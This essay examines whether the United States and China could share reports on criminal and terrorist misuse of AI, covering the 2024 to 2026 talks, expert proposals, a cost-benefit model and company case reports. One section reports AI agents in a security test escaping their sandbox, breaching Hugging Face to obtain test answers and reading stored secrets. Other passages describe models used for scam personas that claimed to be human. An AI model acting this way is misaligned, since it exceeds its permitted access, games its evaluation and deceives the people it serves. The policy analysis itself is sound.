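# Sharing information on terrorist and criminal misuse of AI between the United States and China

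## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China make most of the world's most capable AI models, and fraudsters, hackers and terrorists use those models. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Could they also share information about criminals and terrorists who use AI, and would that be easier than sharing other bad news about AI?

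In an invented example, a gang in a third country runs a fake investment scheme aimed at retirees in Ohio and Guangdong. Nobody in the gang works for either government. The gang pays for accounts with an American AI company under false names and uses the company's model to write patient, friendly messages in English and Mandarin. It also uses a free, downloaded Chinese model to produce the faces and voices of its fake advisers on video calls. The American company can see the accounts and messages, while the police in Guangdong have the complaints and bank transfers, so each side has about half of what an investigator would want.

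The gang is a non-state actor, meaning a person or group not acting for a government. Its scheme is a misuse of AI, because the models do roughly what their makers built them to do and the user applies that to crime. A malfunction is harmful behaviour that no user intended, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, with access to other software) breaking out of the system in which its owner placed it. An "AI incident" can be a misuse, a malfunction or a near miss. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The gang may not need one, since an older and cheaper model can write a convincing message. This affects how to read some of the official language below.

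### Denying access and sharing information

Officials who talk about criminals and AI tend to confuse two aims. One is to keep bad actors from getting access to the models. Companies can check who their customers are, close suspicious accounts, test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and guard its files against theft. Each government can press its own companies to do these things. The two governments might agree on common standards, but neither would have to share information about specific cases.

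The other aim is for the two governments to tell each other about misuse that has already happened. To do this, they need people to send and receive the information, some idea of what to include, and a willingness to reveal how much their own companies and police can detect.

In the invented case, the American company could have denied access by spotting the false names and refusing the accounts. Access to the Chinese model could no longer be denied once its developer had put the files online. To share information, American officials would pass the account records to the police in Guangdong, who could match them against the bank transfers.

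A government can want one of these and refuse the other. The aims can even conflict, because some of the people in Washington who most want to restrict access to American models also want to restrict China's access. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Officials worried about distillation may well be reluctant to show Beijing how American companies detect abuse of their models.

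### From Geneva to the September summit

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement and announced no project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives the fullest summary of the meeting. The American side raised the misuse of AI, "including by China". The Chinese side objected to US restrictions on its AI industry, such as export controls on chips.

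The word "misuse" was part of the discussions from the start, and Geopolitechs takes the Americans to have meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. That seems the natural reading, and it makes the word a complaint about a state rather than about criminals such as fraud gangs. A later promise to fight "misuse" together therefore needs careful reading, because each government has had reason to suspect the other of misusing AI.

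The makeup of the delegations also gives some indication of the talks' purpose. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, with support from agencies responsible for science, planning, the internet and industry. Geopolitechs does not list the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry, among the agencies involved, though its list may be incomplete. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping added one point of substance in Lima that November by affirming that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

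Non-state actors first came up in May 2026, around President Trump's visit to Beijing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol for best practices. Having just described the sharp rise in the power of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, he said the protocol's purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

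This is the clearest American statement on the subject, and it is only about denying access. Bessent did not say whether "get ahold of" meant thieves stealing a model's files or criminals opening an ordinary account. He also did not say what one government should tell the other once somebody has gained access. "These models" referred to the strongest ones, which a gang of fraudsters may not be using.

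It is also unclear whether Beijing ever accepted the idea. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI. As Geopolitechs reports it, his answer was about development, governance and the well-being of the international community, and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Trump himself was lukewarm. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to put up while the two countries were competing.

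By July, officials had tentatively planned a first meeting for September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The report said the agenda would be the risks of frontier models and tensions from the AI race. The meeting was held as part of the trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's New York headquarters, according to Huxiu. China's commerce ministry later described the AI part as the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

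The alert line was Bessent's main interest that weekend. He said afterwards that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks and a way to communicate about safety incidents. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) describes an emergency hotline. Its example of a major risk is an agent that has run out of control, which is a malfunction in the terms used here.

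Two days before the New York meeting, CNN reported a second example, a near miss from the spring, which Huxiu retells. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled before a senior analyst reread the report and found the claim baseless. Huxiu's commentator suggests, based on the dates, that this scare led to the incident channel, but he admits that neither government has connected the two, so this remains a guess. Most people would picture this kind of error, made by one state about another, when they hear of a hotline for AI, and it does not involve criminals.

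### The September texts

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September 2026, and the Chinese State Council published an English text the next day. Each includes three sentences on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article, quotes both passages, which are similar enough to compare directly.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
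|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree[d] on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

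The two governments clearly worked from a common draft. Both wrote of a "next" exchange, presumably because they counted the New York session as the first. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, while in the Chinese text the two sides agreed to create it. In both versions, the two sides had agreed to set up the channel but had not yet done so.

The most noticeable difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability, and under that definition the American text would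 not cover a scam run with a cheap model. The White House probably did not mean this, since the administration uses the phrase for AI in general, but an official who did not want to report a case could use the wording as an excuse.

Neither passage defines an incident or mentions non-state actors, crime or terrorism. Neither does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short notice from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Chinese phrase for the channel, in Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), is no more precise, because the word for "incident", *shijian*, can mean almost any event. Berkowitz observed at the time that nobody had made clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, or what notice each side would give the other.

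The two governments' statements mention crime, but not in their passages on AI. Both noted recent arrests in fentanyl cases, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in ABC News. This suggests that the drafters had crises between states in mind, as does the Chinese statement's provision for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Still, the omission may reflect the usual vagueness of summit texts, and the term "AI incident" may be broad enough to cover fraud.

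The September texts therefore support sharing information, without specifying what the information would be about. In May, Bessent had mentioned the non-state actors but did not mention sharing information.

Summing up the visit, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said that the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). "Jointly" is a stronger word than anything in the published passages on AI. Preventing misuse could include telling each other about cases, but it could equally mean parallel rules for companies. Wang also did not say whose misuse he meant, which is a significant omission after Geneva.

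In early October a Chinese state-media account offered a more detailed picture of what was still open. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who explained that time had been short and that the two countries would take up the specifics in November. They would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk. Then they would have to settle the following:

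- which incidents a government must report, and how soon
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report

This is full information sharing, with deadlines and consequences, and it goes well beyond anything American officials have described in public. But the examples are models that escape or slip out of control. The same article later mentions deepfakes as a threat to social trust, in connection with bringing more countries into the discussion, and not as something that requires notification. Huxiu had already identified a likely dispute over who decides that a threat is serious enough to report, and whether one side may set that threshold alone.

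### November 2026

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report, gives his purpose as guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Testing before release is at least partly a way of denying access, since a developer who finds a dangerous ability can hold the model back or restrict who may use it. The alert channel is a way of sharing information. The reported parts of the speech do not mention non-state actors, who had been Bessent's central concern in May.

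He had also said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving *its* models, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) put it a week later. If that possessive is deliberate, it shapes what the channel could do for a case like the invented one. Washington would report the misuse of the American model and Beijing that of the Chinese one. A government that found evidence against a gang using only the other side's model would have no obvious place to send it. The same report noted that no public statement had settled who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. (Whether it suits misuse reports at all depends on those details, and on the alternatives.)

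Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, which reported his remark in November 2026, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of these points concerns criminals, either by denying them access to AI or by sharing information about them.

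It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still carried a note that the next round was due that month. Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which again concerns prevention. Officials may have regarded the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, or a meeting beside it, as the promised exchange. As of 5 December 2026, no known public report describes a separate session, a working incident channel, or a case of misuse that one government sent to the other through such a channel. The lack of reports is only weak evidence against them, since neither government would have much reason to announce a tip about a fraud gang while its police were still looking for the people involved.

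## Why might non-state misuse be easier to share than other AI incidents?

In January 2026, eight months before the September summit, a group of American and Chinese experts published a case for exchanging information about non-state actors who misuse AI. They take part in an unofficial ("Track II") dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run since 2019. Kyle Chan made the proposal in *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), and three other members of the dialogue replied in the same collection.

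### The Brookings and Tsinghua essays

Chan's argument begins with price. For a few hundred dollars, anyone can use a model that outperforms all but the best human programmers. A small group can therefore attempt things that once took an army or an intelligence service, such as a crippling cyberattack on a bank or, the danger that concerns him most, a biological weapon. Neither the United States nor China wants its banks or power grid attacked, so Chan makes three proposals:

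- common safety guidelines for releasing models, so that criminals cannot simply switch to the models of the laxer country
- an exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of what they typed and who they may be
- emergency lines for a crisis, for instance when an attacker disguises an attack on one country to look as if it came from the other

The guidelines are a way of denying access. The exchange of information is what would help with the invented fraud gang, and Chan gives two reasons for it. Each government could learn from real cases and prepare for similar ones, and the two could notice patterns that neither would see alone. He argues that this is feasible because the two countries have already cooperated against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, "albeit to a limited degree". He describes no cases of that cooperation, so his argument for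 feasibility depends on how strong the record is.

Zheng Lefeng gives the clearest reason why cooperation against terrorists and criminals might be easier than other kinds: each government can help against a group that belongs to neither without accepting any limit on its own AI. In talks on weapons or trade, each usually wants to limit the other. But Zheng doubts that two countries are enough. Governments kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials, which they cannot do with AI models that are cheap, easy to copy and in commercial use everywhere. Criminals would move to whichever system had the weakest rules, so Zheng wants any American-Chinese understanding to grow into a wider one, partly through the United Nations.

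This objection is stronger against common guidelines than against an exchange of reports. One lax country can undo a guideline, whereas account records from an American company would help the police in Guangdong whatever the rest of the world did. (Arresting the gang is another matter, since that takes the police of the country where it lives.)

Qi Haotian thinks cooperation is achievable if it deals with specific dangers, such as intrusions into hospital networks, and leaves political values aside. It should also start small, build trust through practice, and not hold back legitimate uses of AI, especially in poorer countries. As first steps, Qi proposes similar safeguards in both countries, limited technical exchanges, and joint discussions of hypothetical scenarios. He does not include reports of real cases, which suggests that even a supporter of cooperation would leave them until later.

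Qi also doubts that anyone can separate state from non-state actors cleanly. Companies, online platforms and individual developers often fall somewhere between the two, and models, data and people move from one side to the other. He concludes that companies and researchers should take part in the arrangements, much as laboratories do in epidemic warning systems. The overlap also complicates misuse reports, because a report about a gang that acts for a state, or with its protection, is also a complaint about a government.

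The remaining author, Michael O'Hanlon, supports sharing information on known dangerous actors but asks whether it would be enough. He expects such efforts to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose and do not use the same technologies against each other, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist. He may be right that preventing an engineered pandemic requires these conditions, but sharing a tip about a fraud gang requires much less goodwill. A crisis over Taiwan would probably end those tips too.

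### Five kinds of incident

The September agreement does not require either government to report anything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to become more transparent, and notes that they come without enforcement or verification. Each side will therefore choose what to report, based largely on whom the news embarrasses, what it reveals about the sender, and whether the recipient can act on it.

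| Incident | Whom it embarrasses | What a report reveals about the sender | Can the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a gang in a third country | Mildly, the company whose model the gang used | How that company spots abuse | Often, if it has victims, bank records or suspects |
| Malfunction at the sender's own laboratory | The sender | Weak controls, and the abilities of unreleased models | Rarely, unless the system has reached its networks |
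| Theft or copying of the sender's model | The recipient, if its companies did it | How the sender detects copying | Yes, but against its own companies |
| State cyber operation | The state behind it | What the sender's defenders and spies can see | Yes, but it would have to admit the operation |
| Military accident | The sender's armed forces | How those forces use AI, and where it fails | Yes, by holding back, if the message arrives in time |

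The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, shows what a malfunction report can involve. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July describes an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face reported the case to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents.

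Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around their closed test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them, though nobody had asked them to attack another company.

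OpenAI's full technical report, released in late August, was much more awkward for the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call had let the test continue. The agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to that tool. Training had sometimes rewarded the models for this sort of behaviour. That same week, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

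If American officials had sent all this to Beijing in July, Chinese officials would have learned what an unreleased American model could do and how OpenAI had failed to contain it. They could have searched Chinese networks for similar traces and fixed the same flaw, but OpenAI was already reporting the flaw to the vendor. The United States would have gained little from their help.

Still, OpenAI did publish the story, so malfunctions can be reported. It had less to lose by then because the victim had already gone public. A private warning between governments would matter most in the days before publication, when the sender has the most to hide.

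The breach also shows why it is difficult to share only one kind of incident. Between 16 and 21 July, an outsider would probably have attributed it to a criminal or a state. Hugging Face itself wrote of an "attacker" who might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a free model. Officials who had promised to report only non-state misuse would have had to classify the breach before they knew its cause. Any who feared that a laboratory in their own country might be responsible would have had a good reason to delay reporting it.

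The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for its investigation refused to process the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, takes this as a sign of how much international cooperation matters when AI fails. The episode is weak evidence about cooperation between governments, since the model was free to download and no official in either country had to agree to anything.

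Copying is harder to share information about because the country reporting it is the victim and the suspect is in the country receiving the report. On 22 July, the White House technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model with knowledge covertly taken from Anthropic's Fable 5. Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), notes that K3 was released only 15 days after Fable 5 returned to the global market, which several engineers thought was too little time for such copying. Moonshot credits its own design. The administration has published no proof. It may have none, but publishing even good proof would show Chinese companies how Americans detect copying.

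The same problem is worse for state cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to automate espionage against about 30 organisations. Reporting that case privately to Beijing would have meant asking the Chinese government to investigate an operation in which it was itself a suspect. Khalid adds that, according to press reports, the US National Security Agency has been preparing an Anthropic model for offensive operations. Neither government is likely to tell the other about its own operations.

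Military accidents are the strongest alternative to non-state misuse as a subject for information sharing, because a timely warning could prevent a war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that the false report about the Chinese cargo ship "almost started a war". In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which one side could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

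But in the same Reuters report, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer a call. They refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and she expects them to stay silent in any crisis until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Most non-state misuse can wait that long, which is an advantage Chan does not mention. A fraud report loses value over a few days as the money moves, but the delay does not lead to military action.

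### The sender's choice

These comparisons can be written as a rule. A government should share a report if

pB + R > E + qL

where

- p is the chance that the recipient acts on the report
- B is the benefit to the sender if the recipient does act
- R is the value of the reports that the sender expects in return
- E is the cost of exposing how the sender detects such cases
- q is the chance that somebody turns the report against the sender
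- L is the loss to the sender if that happens.

Experts in both countries have raised concerns related to some of these terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University puts reciprocity first among her principles for cooperation and applies it to incident reports, according to aisafetychina's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). She also warns that China would not accept a passive role in a system that the United States alone had defined. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warned in *Topics for Track IIs* about "unintended capabilities disclosure", meaning that people in a safety discussion may reveal how advanced their country's more dangerous AI is. This concern is close to E but broader.

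The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the scale is arbitrary.

| Illustrative case | p | B | R | E | q | L | pB + R | E + qL | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud from a third country | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| Malfunction at the sender's own laboratory | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 | No |
| Misuse by a suspected proxy of the recipient | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | No |

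In the fraud case, sharing has a 50% chance of producing a benefit of 10, for an expected value of 5, and the reports expected in return add 2. But the sender reveals detection methods worth 1 and takes a 10% risk of losing 10.

It is hard to reverse this result by changing one number. Even if the recipient never sends anything back, the sender gains 5 and loses 2. The risk of the report being turned against the sender would have to rise above 0.6, or the harm from exposure above 6. The harm from exposure seems more likely to rise, because the methods that catch a fraudster's false accounts may also catch a Chinese company copying a model. Several small changes together would also reverse the result. If the recipient acts on one report in ten and returns none, and q is 0.3, the sender gains 1 and loses 4. Those values are plausible in a bad year for relations, which gives O'Hanlon's reservation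 some force.

The malfunction result holds as long as the incident is secret. Even if nobody would ever use the report against the sender, the loss from exposure alone is 5 and the benefits total only 3.2. Once the company has made the incident public, there is almost nothing left to expose, so E falls to about 0. If L also falls to 2, sharing becomes worthwhile, with benefits of 3.2 and a loss of 1. The result also changes if the runaway agent has entered the recipient's networks, because only the recipient can then shut it out, and it will want to. With p at 0.9 and B at 10, the benefits are 11 and the loss is 10, so sharing is barely worthwhile.

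For the suspected proxy, the decision depends mostly on whether the recipient would act. The sender should share if p rose above 0.6, which might happen if the gang had started robbing the recipient's own citizens. The sender could also share only a few indicators (technical traces such as a web domain or a wallet address) and make no accusation, which might lower E to 0.5 and q to 0.1. The cost would then be 1.1, so even a benefit of 2 would justify sharing.

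Qi's doubt matters because the sender often will not know whether a gang is independent or the recipient's proxy. In these examples, sharing leaves the sender 5 better off if the gang is independent and 5 worse off if it is a proxy. The sender should therefore share if it thinks the chance of a proxy is below one half. Other numbers would change that threshold, but a sender does not need to be certain that a gang is independent before reporting it.

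One weakness of the rule is that it treats the sender as one person. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments hold the power to act. In the invented case, the American company would suffer most of the harm from exposure, while retirees and the police would benefit. Officials could therefore conclude that sharing is clearly worthwhile while the company's lawyers conclude the opposite.

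### Other candidates for early cooperation

Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, published her article on 3 September 2026, while officials were preparing for the New York meeting. She divides AI risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which are broad effects on society such as lost jobs. She writes that non-state misuse "offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation", starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But she adds that systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive, and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill, and gives protecting children as her first example.

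The two claims are compatible, because they are about opposite sides of the rule. Talking about children and AI costs a government almost nothing, since it exposes no detection methods and accuses nobody. It also brings the sender little, because most of what the two sides could exchange would be research and policy ideas. Non-state misuse costs more to discuss and offers more in return. If the aim is a pleasant first meeting, children are the better subject, and if the aim is to catch somebody, fraud is. (Some harm to children is itself the work of criminals, and belongs to both.)

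Xiao's support for sharing misuse reports is also less direct than her ranking suggests. To address misuse, she proposes lists of forbidden cyber activities, compatible watermarks for AI-generated material, and cooperation against fraud. She mentions incident reporting when discussing malfunctions, where she thinks agreement is possible despite the rivalry. She may therefore want to begin cooperation with misuse but incident reporting with malfunctions.

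Chan has also moved towards a wider scope. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quoted him in May as favouring the exchange of "limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents". *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, September 2026) goes further and proposes routine sharing on all AI risks and incidents, with shared definitions and a review after each incident. A wide scope would have covered the Hugging Face breach from the first day, whoever turned out to be responsible. But it would also require each government to promise reports that, judging by the numbers above, it would prefer not to send. Godek and Elmgren also note that Washington and Beijing keep dialogues going when the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them.

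The two countries could also share methods instead of real cases. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (July 2026), by the same two commentators who had quoted Chan, argues for a modest exchange of methods between technical experts. The proposed subjects include both misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and malfunctions, such as defective code and mistaken advice. The commentators focus on whether both sides can treat a risk as a technical problem. Sharing methods is probably easier than sharing cases because it doesn't require either side to accuse anyone, but it would not have helped the police in Guangdong work out whose accounts to look at.

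### Objections to any channel with Beijing

Some American politicians distrust the idea of a channel with China, regardless of what information it would carry. After Trump's May visit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The disagreement does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks because both countries face threats from AI, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted to see the details.

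The United States and China may be able to share information without trusting each other. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue has lasted through several bad periods because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", according to Brookings (2026), though private experts risk less than governments do. Distrust still makes sharing less attractive, because a sender who distrusts the recipient will expect less action, fewer reports in return and more abuse of what it sends.

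Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in July that talks let the United States see where China is going with AI, where it is failing, and what its vulnerabilities are. She also spoke of exploiting those vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a good reason to share as little as possible.

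Blumenthal's worry about theft applies least to a report on a gang in a third country. Such a report would contain account names, messages and bank transfers, and the only company secret in it would be a hint of how the American company found the gang. A malfunction report like OpenAI's would have given a rival far more to study.

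## What would a shared misuse report contain?

Before a government can send a misuse report, it usually has to get the evidence from a company, because a criminal's conversations with a chatbot sit on the servers of whoever runs the model. Chan lists five kinds of information that the two countries could exchange about such people:

- the type of activity
- examples of prompts (what the user typed) and outputs (what the model produced)
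- patterns of behaviour
- the likely intended outcome
- the individuals or groups who may be responsible

American AI companies already gather all of this when they investigate misuse, and they publish some of it.

### How a company builds a case

An investigation often starts when a classifier, a program that scans conversations for signs of fraud, malware or other forbidden uses, flags an account. Sometimes it starts with a tip from another company. Investigators then read the conversations, look for other accounts that the same people control, and work out what the group is doing. They ban the accounts and decide what to pass on to other companies and the authorities.

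OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a case that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI traced a network of ChatGPT accounts to Cambodia, and probably to Poipet, a city known for its scam compounds (closed sites where gangs run online fraud). Some users posed as romantic partners and steered targets towards investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake gambling bonuses or pretended to be police officers collecting fines. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, invent people, and produce images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

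The network also used ChatGPT for office work, some of which suggested forced labour. Job advertisements for "chatters" in Poipet promised flights, meals, visas and work permits. Other users kept records of workers' debts, fines and wage deductions, and a few conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could not tell which users were acting against their will.

The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars. These figures come from the scammers' own messages, and OpenAI could not verify them. Two earlier Cambodian cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also rely on scammers' unverified accounts. In one of them, which targeted Indonesian men, daily staff reports gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum the gang hoped to extract at the end. Police with access to the victims'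 bank records could check these detailed reports.

OpenAI banned the Poipet accounts and gave indicators to industry partners and "relevant authorities". It did not name the authorities or any suspects, and it did not publish the indicators.

### How much misuse there is to report

Nobody knows how much crime involves AI. AI companies can count only the misuse they catch, and the most detailed count is of hacking. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives each attack technique a code. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

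Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues also scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of users who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

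Some of this rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also picked accounts that had left enough detail to classify, so the 832 accounts are neither a full count of malicious users nor a random sample of them. The study covers a suspected state espionage campaign, and its figures don't separate states from criminals. The study is good evidence that companies can describe misuse in a common format, but weaker evidence of how fast crime is growing.

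The largest recent fraud case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that also covers hacking, surveillance and weapons. An app studio based in China built more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States and told them everyone on the apps was human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio also used real workers, roughly one for every three AI personas, to handle video calls and other checks that might have exposed the deception. Users paid for coins to keep the conversations going.

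This case is closer to the invented fraud gang than Poipet is, because the studio combined models from several companies. Claude ran the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model made pictures. Anthropic already divides a case according to who can use each part. It shared its findings with the other developers and published web domains, a network address, the names of the apps and an outline of how they had evaded app-store reviews. It left the identities of the apps' registered publishers out of the public report and gave them directly to Apple and Google.

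Government warnings at the end of 2026 concern hacking more than fraud. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre blamed freely available hacking frameworks, which are software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step, combined with either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The centre added that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that ordinary security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks.

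On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world. It lists about a hundred internet addresses that the attackers used and describes how defenders can recognise ARTEX, one of the frameworks they used. In *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, Skinner (2026) notes that the bureau named no suspects and announced no arrests, and that an executive order requires the phrase "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The FBI applies this term to people running off-the-shelf hacking tools, which makes it harder to argue that the September summit's "SI incidents" exclude ordinary criminals.

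Anyone in Beijing can read the FBI's list, so part of what a misuse report would contain is already available in China without an agreement. Much less information reaches the United States from China. No major Chinese AI developer is known to publish case reports comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though Chinese police do publicise individual frauds. In 2023, police in the city of Baotou described how a man had transferred 4.3 million yuan after a video call from a fraudster who had used AI to take on a friend's face. But other developers can learn little from such accounts about how the fraudster used the model, because the accounts start from the victim and the bank.

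Part of the reason may be that many of the leading Chinese models are free to download, and developers cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Chinese companies that also run their models as online services do have records of those users. For downloaded models, the best evidence would come from phones and computers seized by police. American officials should therefore expect Chinese reports to contain more about money and suspects, and less about prompts, than their own.

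### What an investigator could do with the Poipet file

OpenAI did not say where the Poipet victims lived. Suppose some lived in Guangdong and a fraud investigator there received the company's full file through the two governments.

A description of the *activity* would help her connect complaints. One victim has reported a fake police officer, another a gold-trading scheme and a third a lover who needed money, and different stations may be handling the cases. Once she knows that one network ran all three scams, she can check whether the money went to the same accounts. OpenAI would reveal almost nothing new, since it has already published this much.

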